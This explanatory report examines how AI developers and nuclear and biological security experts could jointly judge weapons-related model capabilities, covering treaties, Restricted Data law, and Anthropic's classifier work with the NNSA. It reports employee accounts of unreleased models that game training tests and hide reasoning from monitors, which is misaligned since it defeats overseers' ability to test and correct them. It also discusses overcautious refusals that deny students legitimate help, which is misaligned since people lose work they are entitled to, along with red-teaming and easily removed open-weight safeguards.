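# The governance gap between AI developers and nonproliferation experts in nuclear and biological security

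## The two groups and the rules each works under

Artificial intelligence companies now test their most capable models for knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon. Judging the results requires understanding both what the models can do and what makes a weapon feasible, and one organisation rarely has both kinds of expertise. Frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, understand the models. Weapons experts work in weapons laboratories, governments, universities and arms control institutes. The governance gap is the lack of settled arrangements for combining the two groups' expertise before a company releases a model. Nonproliferation, the laws, treaties and practices meant to stop such weapons from spreading, developed around governments rather than the companies that build these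 models.

In an ordinary case, a developer's safety team might run its usual tests on a new model and find that scores have risen slightly on most subjects but jumped on a set of nuclear engineering or virology problems. The team, mostly machine learning engineers, can confirm that the result is real and that the model did not simply memorise the answers. But they cannot tell whether the model would help someone trying to build a weapon. It may have learned only what any graduate student in the field learns, or it may have learned something whose absence used to stop people from building one.

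Anthropic acknowledges in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that nuclear information is so sensitive that a private company struggles to evaluate the risk alone. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that companies may recognise a new capability first, but weapons and conflict experts are needed to judge when it creates a concrete danger.

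### From a test score to a risk

The safety team ran a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do. Testers often reduce or remove the model's protections first so that refusals don't hide its abilities. An accounting firm that has a model complete fifty old tax returns and then grades them is also running a capability evaluation. Developers' published safety policies rely heavily on such tests. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, found that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company commits to stronger protections.

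A high score alone doesn't establish much. Uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools they already have, is harder to measure. Suppose a trial recruits 200 people who have never repaired a boiler, and gives half of them the model and the other half manuals and a search engine. If 70 people in the first group get the boiler running and 68 in the second, the uplift is tiny, however fluent the model's advice was. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) reserve "uplift" for help to novices and use "raising the ceiling" for when AI makes already skilled people more capable. A trial that recruits only beginners can't measure that second kind of help.

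Testers need a threat model, which is a description of who might cause harm, by what route, and which steps are hard for them. Different adversaries call for different precautions. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) criticise the AI field for fixating on the "lone wolf virus terrorist" and paying far less attention to states and organised groups. If they are right, a company can test carefully but still focus on the wrong adversary.

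To AI developers, safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that reduce misuse of a model. Nuclear specialists have for decades used the same word for the measures by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. A developer and an inspector can therefore discuss "strengthening safeguards" without realizing at first that they mean different things.

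Most model safeguards also depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the files of an open-weight model, and the developer can't change or withdraw those copies. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, warn that a malicious user can easily disable the safeguards on such models. They conclude that those who guard nuclear sites must therefore do more of the protective work.

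### Who knows what, and whom they answer to

Safety teams inside frontier developers know how a model behaves under pressure and how its abilities have changed since the last version. They can also see what users ask it, while governments, according to Hersman and Nelson, lack data on suspicious users. These teams answer to company executives. *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, in War on the Rocks, points out that a few company heads decide, as individuals, whether to release a model that others could later use to cause harm. The teams work at commercial speed, with months between one model and the next.

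Some developers have begun to hire weapons specialists. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) describes an Anthropic advertisement for a manager of chemical weapons and explosives policy, which asked for at least five years' experience in the field. Sofi objects that such people do a treaty inspector's job but answer to a board and a chief executive instead of to governments. An employee can probably see more of a model than any treaty inspector sees of a country's nuclear programme, but lacks independence and has no duty to tell an outside body what the tests found.

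In the United States, the deepest knowledge of nuclear weapons is in national laboratories such as Los Alamos and in the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency of the Department of Energy. The NNSA maintains the nuclear stockpile, as Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) notes, and also works to counter proliferation. Scientists at the NNSA and the laboratories can tell real obstacles from ones that only look difficult to outsiders. But they answer to the government, and much of what they know is Restricted Data, nuclear weapons information that US law keeps secret unless the government releases it. They therefore cannot freely explain to a developer what is wrong with a model's answer. Bajema and Zarka add that nuclear experts accustomed to slow change may grow complacent about AI, which moves faster.

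Biosecurity has no single institution like the NNSA. Its experts include microbiologists, epidemiologists, public health officials and policy researchers, who answer to different universities, agencies and companies. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), biosecurity experts may ask how AI changes the barriers to misuse, while developers may put capability gains and deployment first. Much of the biosecurity experts' evidence comes from laboratory work, which is slow even under commercial pressure.

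Arms control institutes, such as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, study how states have acquired weapons, concealed programmes and negotiated limits. They answer to boards and funders and have no authority over anyone, which makes them useful hosts for meetings between developers, governments and weapons experts. The James Martin Center launched a series of such meetings, the Asilomar Process, in April 2026. The institutes' research can be slow, however. Bajema and Zarka's study took a year, which is longer than many AI models stay current.

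Diplomats and inspectors work for governments or for bodies that governments own. CNN reports that the IAEA has 181 member states, about 2,500 employees and a 35-country board that meets five times a year. The agency regularly sends a core group of about 275 inspectors into the field, according to an undated IAEA bulletin. These inspectors know nuclear sites and records intimately, but their work doesn't require them to know how a language model behaves.

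Very few people work in both AI development and nonproliferation. When Case Lackner and Kara brought nuclear security experts and AI developers together in 2025, they found that the two communities had hardly interacted. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) observe in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that developers who want to close this gap by hiring face stiff competition for a small pool of qualified people. Several speakers at a February 2026 roundtable in Washington, recorded in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), described the gap as a translation problem between communities that do not yet share language, assumptions or incentives. Some governments have set up AI testing centres to act as intermediaries between the two, including the US centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

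### Rules for states and materials

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is a bargain between governments. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections of their civilian nuclear activities. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promise to work towards disarmament. Inspectors visit declared sites, review operating records, and rely on seals and cameras between visits (Allison and Herzog, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, 2025). According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force by the end of June 2025, and 144 of them also had an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. In the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, inspections cover only selected civilian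 facilities.

Nuclear controls track material rather than knowledge, for reasons that Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace traces to 1945 in an essay for the Washington roundtable. The scientists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, already understood that there was no single secret to keep and that the physics would become common knowledge. But very few materials can fuel a nuclear weapon, and the IAEA can state in advance what quantity of each is significant, so governments built their controls around something that inspectors could count. Panda doubts that AI offers a good equivalent. Computing power is the usual candidate, but a model's abilities also depend on its data, training methods and design, and private firms hold most of the computers.

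The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. A government can accuse another of cheating, but the convention has no standing body of inspectors to send. Shaw and colleagues note that the convention still lacks an effective way to verify compliance, and they expect this gap to matter more as AI enters practical work in synthetic biology.

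Both treaties bind states, which pass their obligations on through national law. A reactor operator, for example, accounts for its fuel because its government has made promises to the IAEA. These obligations don't cover a company that sells general-purpose software. An AI developer holds no nuclear material and runs no plant that an inspector would visit. A model that helps a student revise virology is not a biological weapon on any ordinary reading of the BWC, even if it might also help someone with worse intentions. Inspectors alone would not close the gap. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 member states, a legally binding verification system and a declared wish to work with AI companies, but Sofi points out that it cannot compel a company to hand over any evaluation.

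National AI laws have only begun to address this gap. California's SB-53 and parts of the European Union's AI Act require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing risk, and New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties in 2027. As of April 2026, Sofi found none that dealt specifically with evaluations for weapons risk.

The treaty bodies also adapt slowly, usually after something has gone wrong. Allison and Herzog trace the additional protocol to the discovery in 1991 that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear programme that inspectors had mostly missed. States review the NPT every five years. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that the 2026 conference ended without consensus on an outcome document. According to Shaw and colleagues, the negotiators had removed every reference to AI from the draft.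 The next regular review would fall in 2031.

### Scarce material and published biology

Nuclear and biological weapons pose different problems for anyone judging an AI model. States hold nearly all the detailed knowledge of how to make a nuclear weapon work, and nuclear material is scarce and guarded. Case Lackner and Kara report the general view that access to this material is the main bottleneck for a non-state group. Biological knowledge is mostly public. Researchers publish it, universities teach it and, as Bajema and Zarka stress, the biotechnology industry uses many of the same techniques to make medicines and improve crops.

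The contrast is one of degree. The basic physics of the bomb is in textbooks, and governments restrict access to dangerous pathogens. Biology also requires tacit knowledge, hands-on skill that people learn through practice and find hard to write down. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, from an institute that works on nuclear and biological threats, says that building a biological agent from an AI design is not trivial, but that the technical barriers continue to fall.

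Still, the difference affects how testers can evaluate a model. The people best able to judge its answers on nuclear weapons may be forbidden to share the criteria they would use. Biology has no single set of criteria, and the knowledge needed to write one is spread across thousands of papers and many scientists who would never call themselves weapons experts. Somebody has to work out which pieces of that knowledge matter in combination.

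A chatbot cannot supply nuclear material, so a lone actor with excellent nuclear advice still cannot build a weapon. In biology, more of the barrier is knowledge and skill, some of which a model might supply, so the same improvement in a model may be more worrying there. This is a fair reason for developers to have put biology first, but it holds mainly for small groups and individuals. Bajema and Zarka's experts thought that capable states stood to gain most from AI, and Bajema and Zarka warn that attention to biology could crowd out nuclear risks. Their experts were also fairly confident that AI could not replace tacit knowledge, but that judgement dates from 2025 and has held up less well than the argument about material.

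Allison and Herzog are less reassured. They think AI may lower the tacit knowledge barrier in nuclear work too, and that governments once deterred by the complexity of a weapons programme may come to see one as feasible. Unlike a lone actor, a government with its own reactors, trained engineers and a budget may be short mainly of expert advice.

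## Why developers may see a capability first and cannot judge it alone

The argument for bringing developers and weapons experts together comes mainly from two articles by researchers linked to the James Martin Center. Herzog and colleagues made it in June 2026, and Shaw and colleagues developed it in July. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers usually learn of a serious new risk before governments or international organisations can respond.
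2. Companies improve their models much faster than the institutions that work to prevent nuclear war and biological catastrophe can adapt.
3. Only people who understand weapons and conflict can judge when a new capability creates a concrete danger.
4. Developers, governments and security experts each see part of the picture, and they have no standing forum in which to combine the parts.
5. They therefore need such a forum, where they can decide together which capabilities deserve closer scrutiny or limits.

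Models improve too quickly for governments to study each one after its release and write rules before the next. Developers cannot judge the danger alone, because that takes specialist knowledge. The argument also assumes that developers and experts lack a shared forum. This premise is the easiest to overstate, because some companies already consult experts and agencies one at a time. Herzog and colleagues accept that companies have shown restraint, but they call it ad hoc and say that the industry has often stopped short of restricting its own valuable models. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026), which came out of the conference behind both articles, asks developers to recognise before release how a capability may lower practical barriers to proliferation, which a company without weapons experts would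 struggle to do.

### What only the developer can see

A developer trains and tests a model, and its staff often use it, before any customer can. Some models never reach customers. In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, its leading model at the time. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), staff used Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer measured the improvements.

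Three months later, Axios's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, from more than two dozen sources, that the gap between what AI can do and what people can control was widening dangerously fast. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which summarises the Axios report, says the unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and that some wanted training to stop. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that it may hold releases back even at a cost. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

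The employees' reported fears are about controlling the models, not about weapons. They described models that learn to game the tests used in training and hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. These accounts don't show that an unreleased model could help build a weapon, but they are strong evidence that developers see capabilities well before outsiders do. Such behavior also makes it harder to test models for weapons capabilities, since a model that misleads its monitors may mislead its testers. And if companies keep their best models for internal use, weapons experts will have to judge systems they can't even try as customers.

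A company's lead over its rivals is short. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, it expected others to release similar models within six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). If capabilities relevant to weapons spread at the same rate, the first developer to notice one would have at most 18 months to find out what it means before competitors sell it too, which is less than a third of the usual time between NPT review conferences.

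Developers can also test a model without its safeguards. Outsiders can do this only by invitation, usually with conditions, unless the model is open-weight. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a republished New York Times investigation, reports that an AI company hired the Stanford microbiologist David Relman to test a chatbot before its release. Relman found some of its answers chilling, and the company then added protections that he considered insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the company, so other experts can't check who was right.

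Finally, developers hold the records of what users ask. In September 2026 Anthropic documented, for the first time, incidents of misuse that could support bioweapons development, and Google reported one user who had tried to create a guide to developing such a weapon. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, which discusses both disclosures, explains that biological tools have so many legitimate uses that using one reveals almost nothing about a person's intent. Anthropic therefore also considered the user's country and institution, and whether the user had tried to hide their identity or location. In one case its classifiers, AI systems that sort conversations into concerning and benign, did not block a request about attenuating (weakening) a pathogen, which vaccine researchers do routinely. Anthropic could read the whole conversation but still needed a biologist's judgement to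 decide whether it was worrying.

### Why the hard step matters more than the score

Suppose that a project has five steps and fails if any one of them fails. It might be a restaurant in a town that grants a licence to only one applicant in twenty. The owner has a 90% chance of finding premises, and the same chance of hiring a cook, getting a loan and fitting out the kitchen, but only a 5% chance of getting the licence. If the steps are independent, the overall chance of opening is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05, or about 3.3%. An AI model could change that figure a little or a lot, depending on where it helps:

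| What the model changes | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.3% |
| One easy step rises from 90% to 100% | 3.6% |
| All four easy steps rise from 90% to 100% | 5.0% |
| The hard step rises from 5% to 25% | 16.4% |

Even with perfect help on everything except the licence, the owner has only a 5% chance of success. Help with the licence makes success five times as likely, even though the town would still turn the owner down three times out of four.

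A weapons project also has easy and hard steps, and a benchmark score does not show which are which. Suppose a project has four easy steps and one hard one, and a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, has 20 questions on each. One new model answers four more questions correctly on each easy step and gains 16 points. Another answers six more correctly on the hard step and gains six points. A safety team comparing totals would worry about the first model, but an expert who knew which step was hard would worry about the second.

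Real test results can diverge in a similar way. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that a 2025 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on laboratory troubleshooting questions, while in a trial with 153 novices, a mid-2025 model gave no significant help with laboratory tasks. Today's models are much stronger, so the trial is a poor guide to how much they would help novices. But it shows that a model can beat specialists on a test without making beginners much more capable.

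Weapons experts don't always agree on which step is hard. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to establish whether lack of knowledge is what stops people. In The Star, virus specialist Gustavo Palacios doubts that an amateur could assemble a virus at all, while Jens Kuhn, another virus specialist, thinks that experienced groups may have more trouble turning a virus into a weapon than assembling one. They may both be right, because they have different adversaries in mind. A developer that has not chosen a threat model cannot know which adversary's difficulties to test.

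Developers may also be testing the wrong stage of a biological attack. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, told Transformer that the operational side is less well understood than the laboratory work that most evaluations focus on. Anthropic acknowledged in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, that it had a limited understanding of the threat actors and the relevant capabilities, partly because it lacked access to restricted information.

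The five-step calculation treats the steps as independent, which they rarely are in a real project. A group skilled enough to manage the hard step would probably manage the easy ones too, which would put its overall chance nearer 5% than 3.3%. The calculation also leaves out the fact that help with easy steps can free time and money for the hard one, and that a group may be able to try again. Ten independent attempts at a step with a 5% success rate give a 40% chance of at least one success, so a model could be dangerous just by making attempts quicker, even if it didn't improve the odds of any one attempt.

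An actor can also switch routes. Suppose a second route has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, for an overall chance of 3.1%, slightly worse than the first route. If a model raises the chance at every step to 70%, the overall chance rises to 16.8%, about the same gain as the first route got from the improvement on its hard step. An expert who watched only the old obstacle would miss this change, but a safety team that noticed a broad rise in scores might catch it. Developers therefore contribute more than access to the model, because they may be the first to see that it has improved broadly.

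### Where each group can be wrong

A developer has a model first but may not be the first to discover what it can do. For the investigation republished in The Star, scientists shared more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots, including publicly available ones, had given answers the scientists found dangerous. The companies replied that the conversations lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished plausible-sounding text from what a person would need to act. Google said its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions.

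Google's response could mean that its own tests missed the problem, or that it knew about the answers and considered them acceptable until outsiders objected. The first explanation would weaken the claim that developers learn of dangers early, but either would strengthen the case for outside expertise. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, told the newspaper that companies can't fix a problem unless an expert warns them about it.

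Google also said that its own biology experts had reviewed the conversations Esvelt shared and judged the information public and harmless. Most of the relevant science is public, so a developer that hires biologists could perhaps judge biological risks alone. But Esvelt disagreed with Google's biologists about the same conversations, and those biologists work for the company that sells the model. An independent review could at least show whether they disagreed about the science or about how much risk to accept. Hiring would help less in nuclear work, because hiring a physicist does not give an AI company access to Restricted Data.

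Developers also have commercial reasons both to exaggerate danger and to play it down. A warning can advertise a product's power, and Fortune (2026) reports that sceptics see such warnings as part of a push to make AI products seem all-powerful. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, answered that his fears were not a "marketing stunt". Someone who has just left a company gains less from promoting its products, although that doesn't make Coxon's forecast correct.

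But a company that admits too much danger may lose customers or invite regulation. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies trying to persuade investors that their businesses were sound and growing while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. Daily Sabah reports that some employees feared executives would put profit ahead of safety. In Time, Hersman and Nelson attribute the companies' public commitments on weapons risks to both genuine concern and fear of being sued. A developer's warnings and reassurances are therefore weak evidence until someone independent has examined the tests behind them.

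Weapons experts have biases too, because they learned what is difficult from past programmes whose scientists did not have today's tools. Bajema and Zarka's experts doubted that AI could replace tacit knowledge, but researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center argue that language models and open-source biological tools can substitute for knowledge that once took decades to acquire.

Götting's team was also initially shocked, Transformer reports, when a model beat most virologists on the troubleshooting test the team had built to probe hands-on knowledge. Götting then wondered whether such knowledge is called tacit only because people need years of practice to hold so many scattered facts in mind. A language model can hold those facts, and if he is right, some of what experts regard as skill is information that nobody had assembled. Other parts, such as a steady hand with a pipette, are physical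 abilities.

Shaw and colleagues also warn against letting the field's usual scenario, a terrorist group building a "bomb in a cave", define how experts see the problem. An expert who asks only whether a terrorist could build a bomb may correctly answer no and miss a technically advanced country that could. So giving weapons experts a finished test result and asking for a verdict isn't enough. Developers need to challenge the experts' assumptions about the tools and have their own assumptions about the danger challenged in return.

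### The companies' joint call for a law

In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed a public letter supporting a measure against biological weapons. The letter, published as the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), calls on Congress to make companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA check orders for dangerous sequences, verify their customers and keep records. Makers of the machines that produce such material would also have to screen. Semafor described the letter more broadly, as a call for laws to stop people from using AI to create bioweapons, but it does not call for any limits on AI models.

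The three executives signed alongside biosecurity experts, including Relman and Esvelt, and the heads of DNA manufacturers that would have to comply. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that many sellers already screen orders voluntarily and that a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in February would make it compulsory. Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative and also signed, supports national standards but stresses that other protections are also needed.

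Sceptics had two replies, one of them about the companies' motives. Gizmodo observed that OpenAI had recently taken several steps that seemed meant to make the company and its chief executive look responsible. Signing the letter also placed little burden on AI companies, because most of the work would fall on the sellers of DNA. That is a fair reason not to treat their signatures as proof of restraint. But publicity for AI companies does not explain the signatures of DNA manufacturers or of Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who co-wrote a book criticising exaggerated claims about AI.

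The other reply, from sceptics quoted in The Star, is that chatbots repeat information already on the internet and that making a deadly virus takes years of practical experience. The letter partly concedes the point by calling the evidence about present threats "genuinely mixed". Its signatories rely instead on the trend in AI capabilities and on an argument for screening that predates modern chatbots.

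The five-step calculation helps explain why people who disagree about AI could agree on this law. Improving an attacker's chances at an easy step barely changes the overall chance of success, but halving the chance at any step halves it. If DNA screening makes one necessary step less likely to succeed, it helps whether or not a chatbot has made the others easier. The signatories therefore did not have to agree on how dangerous any particular model was, but deciding whether to release a model requires judging that danger.

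### False alarms and missed dangers

A developer without enough knowledge of weapons can misjudge a capability in two ways. It can treat a harmless improvement as dangerous, or it can release a model that gives someone important help with building a weapon. A developer working alone can make one mistake less often only by making the other more often.

Suppose that developers see 100 jumps in weapons-related scores over several years, and that two of them are truly dangerous. A cautious test flags both, along with 20 of the 98 harmless ones. The developers cannot tell which two of the 22 flagged jumps are dangerous. If they raise the threshold, they may miss one of the dangerous jumps, and if they leave it alone, they must treat 20 harmless jumps as dangerous. A weapons expert who can correctly dismiss 15 of the false alarms would cut the 22 cases to seven without missing either dangerous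 one.

Companies already act on risks that they can neither confirm nor rule out. Herzog and colleagues cite a 2026 safety report which found that several developers had added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models might help novices make chemical or biological weapons. Some of those restrictions may be unnecessary, and users lose legitimate help as a result. Sanderford told The Star that Anthropic, out of caution about biology, accepted that some harmless questions would be refused. A student may then get no help with an ordinary virology assignment, and sceptics quoted in the same investigation argue that restricting models' biological abilities could hold back new drugs. A company that delays a model also loses revenue, and repeated false alarms may make governments slower to react to a real threat.

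False alarms could even affect relations between states. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that American talk of AI superiority and of AI's power to end humanity could change how China interprets US intentions, including those about biological weapons. A country that misreads a rival this way may make its own preparations, which then alarm the rival. The argument is speculative, but it gives developers a reason to be precise in public about what a model can do.

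A missed danger is probably much rarer but could do far more harm. Most experts in the investigation considered a major biological attack unlikely, but an effective weapon could kill millions of people. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from 0.1% to 0.2%, it would add 1,000 expected deaths a year, though most years would pass without any attack. A year without an attack after release would therefore not show that the developer had judged correctly. In the nuclear case, the harm might take longer to appear, as a government weapons programme that advances faster than inspectors expected.

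An overcautious filter is also easier to correct than one that is too permissive, because a developer can loosen a filter in the next update but cannot take back advice that a user has already saved.

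## Testing for nuclear risk when the key knowledge is secret

Weapons scientists cannot freely tell a developer what is wrong with a model's answers about nuclear weapons, because much of what they know is Restricted Data. The company may not even be allowed to share a correct answer that its own staff worked out.

### Information that is born secret

Restricted Data, unlike most government secrets, is classified without an official having to decide that it should be. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes anything the government has declassified, which is why textbooks can explain how a reactor works.

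Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret". Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that it has this status whether it comes from a government laboratory, a private company or a student. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. Anyone who passes on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so, can face fines and imprisonment. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the law.

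The government used that power in 1979, when the Department of Energy sued The Progressive to stop the magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland had written the article using public information and interviews with scientists and department employees. The department accepted that the underlying science was public, but argued that the danger lay in explaining certain concepts together for the first time. The judge, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction, a court order that holds until a full trial.

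The case never went to a full trial. Later that year a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, the government dropped the case, and The Progressive published the article. As a result, no higher court decided whether the born-secret rule violates the constitutional right to free speech. One judge was willing to apply the rule to a writer working from public sources, but that decision does not bind other courts.

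### Applying the rule to models and tests

Much of what a language model does is combine scattered public facts. Zhang and Henderson think a model's instructions for building a bomb could well count as Restricted Data even if every fact in them came from a public source. The Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could then subpoena the developer to examine what the model produces.

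A court would also have to consider what the developer knew. The judge in 1979 seems to have assumed that the magazine had "reason to believe" harm would follow once the information looked harmful. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a court could treat an AI company the same way, especially one that had warned of the danger in advance. Anthropic did so in October 2024, when it wrote that models were getting substantially closer to posing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If courts accepted this reasoning, a company's warnings could count against it, and it might protect itself by testing and publishing less.

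Open-weight models are harder to fit into the law. If people can retrieve nuclear secrets from a model's files, the files may be Restricted Data as soon as training puts the information there. If the developer keeps the files and filters the model's answers, perhaps only the answers would count as Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set thresholds and tell developers how to test for this before release, since nobody can recall an open-weight model afterward.

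Free speech law could limit all of this. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that classifying AI research would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication, which US courts rarely allow. They say the same of restrictions on releasing open models, although they think free speech protection probably does not cover a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. They also treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, so the Act could be a template for new controls as well as a source of legal risk.

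The born-secret rule also makes testing difficult. A useful set of questions about weapons design needs an answer key, and an accurate key would itself describe weapons design. A company whose physicists compiled one from published papers might have created Restricted Data. It could not simply ask a laboratory scientist to check the key, because the corrections would reveal which answers are right. The company could limit the questions to declassified science, but a high score would then show only that the model can reproduce public information.

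In its documentation for o1, a model from 2024, OpenAI explained that it had tested for nuclear risk without classified information or Restricted Data, and so could not fully assess certain steps in weapons development. It believed that the model, with its safeguards in place, could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear weapon, but said that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the Department of Energy.

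State laws may not fill the gap. The Atomic Energy Act has no clause preserving the states' powers over nuclear information, so Zhang and Henderson think it may override parts of state AI laws that cover the same risk. Their example is SB-1047, a failed California bill that would have made developers liable for mass casualties from weapons their models helped create.

### How Anthropic and the NNSA worked together

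Anthropic and the NNSA avoided part of the problem by taking the model to the experts. In April 2024, NNSA staff began red-teaming Anthropic's AI model Claude, starting with Claude 3 Sonnet. They tried to draw out harmful answers so that the company could fix the weaknesses. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. In such a setting, a tester with a security clearance can ask a classified question and compare the model's answer with classified knowledge without anyone at the company seeing the classified material.

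The pilot ran until February 2025 and also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had released that model in June 2024, so customers could already use it during much of the testing. Anthropic did not publish the findings, though it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations.

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators that help to separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic stresses that the NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to use it. Similarly, a bank can tell its cashiers which withdrawals to report as possible fraud without explaining how the fraud works.

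Anthropic's staff then used the list to build a real-time classifier. To check it, they needed conversations whose correct labels they already knew, but the NNSA could not supply classified material and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. So Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated additional artificial ones. The prompts, some concerning and some benign, numbered over 300 in all, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

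Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. The company adjusted the classifier in response and repeated the cycle. Repetition improves a classifier, but it can also inflate the final score if later rounds reuse earlier prompts. In its account, Anthropic does not say whether the published figures come from prompts that were new to the classifier.

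By August 2025, Anthropic was running the classifier on a percentage of real Claude conversations. The classifier soon made mistakes that the artificial prompts had not revealed. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic corrected these errors with a second tool, which uses more context by summarising several flagged conversations together.

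The classifier also flagged some deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than another round of artificial prompts, because the testers had not written their questions with the classifier in mind. But because they did not know about it, they also had not tried to evade it, which a careful adversary would do.

The published results also cover only the classifier. They show how well Anthropic can spot a worrying conversation, but not how much Claude could help the person having it. The NNSA examined that question in its red-teaming, but its findings remain secret.

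### What the accuracy figures can and cannot show

Anthropic reports that in the test on artificial prompts, the classifier detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms. Overall, it labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. These are good results, but their usefulness depends heavily on how rare dangerous conversations are in real life.

Take a million conversations, of which 100 are concerning, and a classifier that detects 95% of those. It catches 95 and misses five. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900, it raises 9,999 false alarms, and a reviewer would have to read about 106 flagged conversations to find one that mattered. The false-alarm rate makes an enormous difference:

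| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

The figure of 100 is illustrative. If one conversation in the million were concerning, even the best classifier in the table would raise about 100 false alarms for a single true one.

Two classifiers with the same overall accuracy can have different detection and false-alarm rates. Suppose two classifiers are each tested on 220 concerning prompts and 80 benign ones, and each makes 12 errors, for an accuracy of 96%. The first misses 12 concerning prompts, so it detects about 95% of them and raises no false alarms. The second wrongly flags 12 benign prompts, so it detects every concerning prompt but has a false-alarm rate of 15%. At that rate, it would raise about 150,000 false alarms on the million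 conversations. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate on those conversations, because nearly all of them are harmless.

Anthropic's results look like those of the first classifier. Anthropic's three percentages are consistent with each other only if roughly 73% of the prompts were concerning and 27% were benign, or about 80 benign prompts in a set of 300. That mixture is sensible because measuring detection requires many concerning prompts, but it leaves few benign ones for measuring false alarms.

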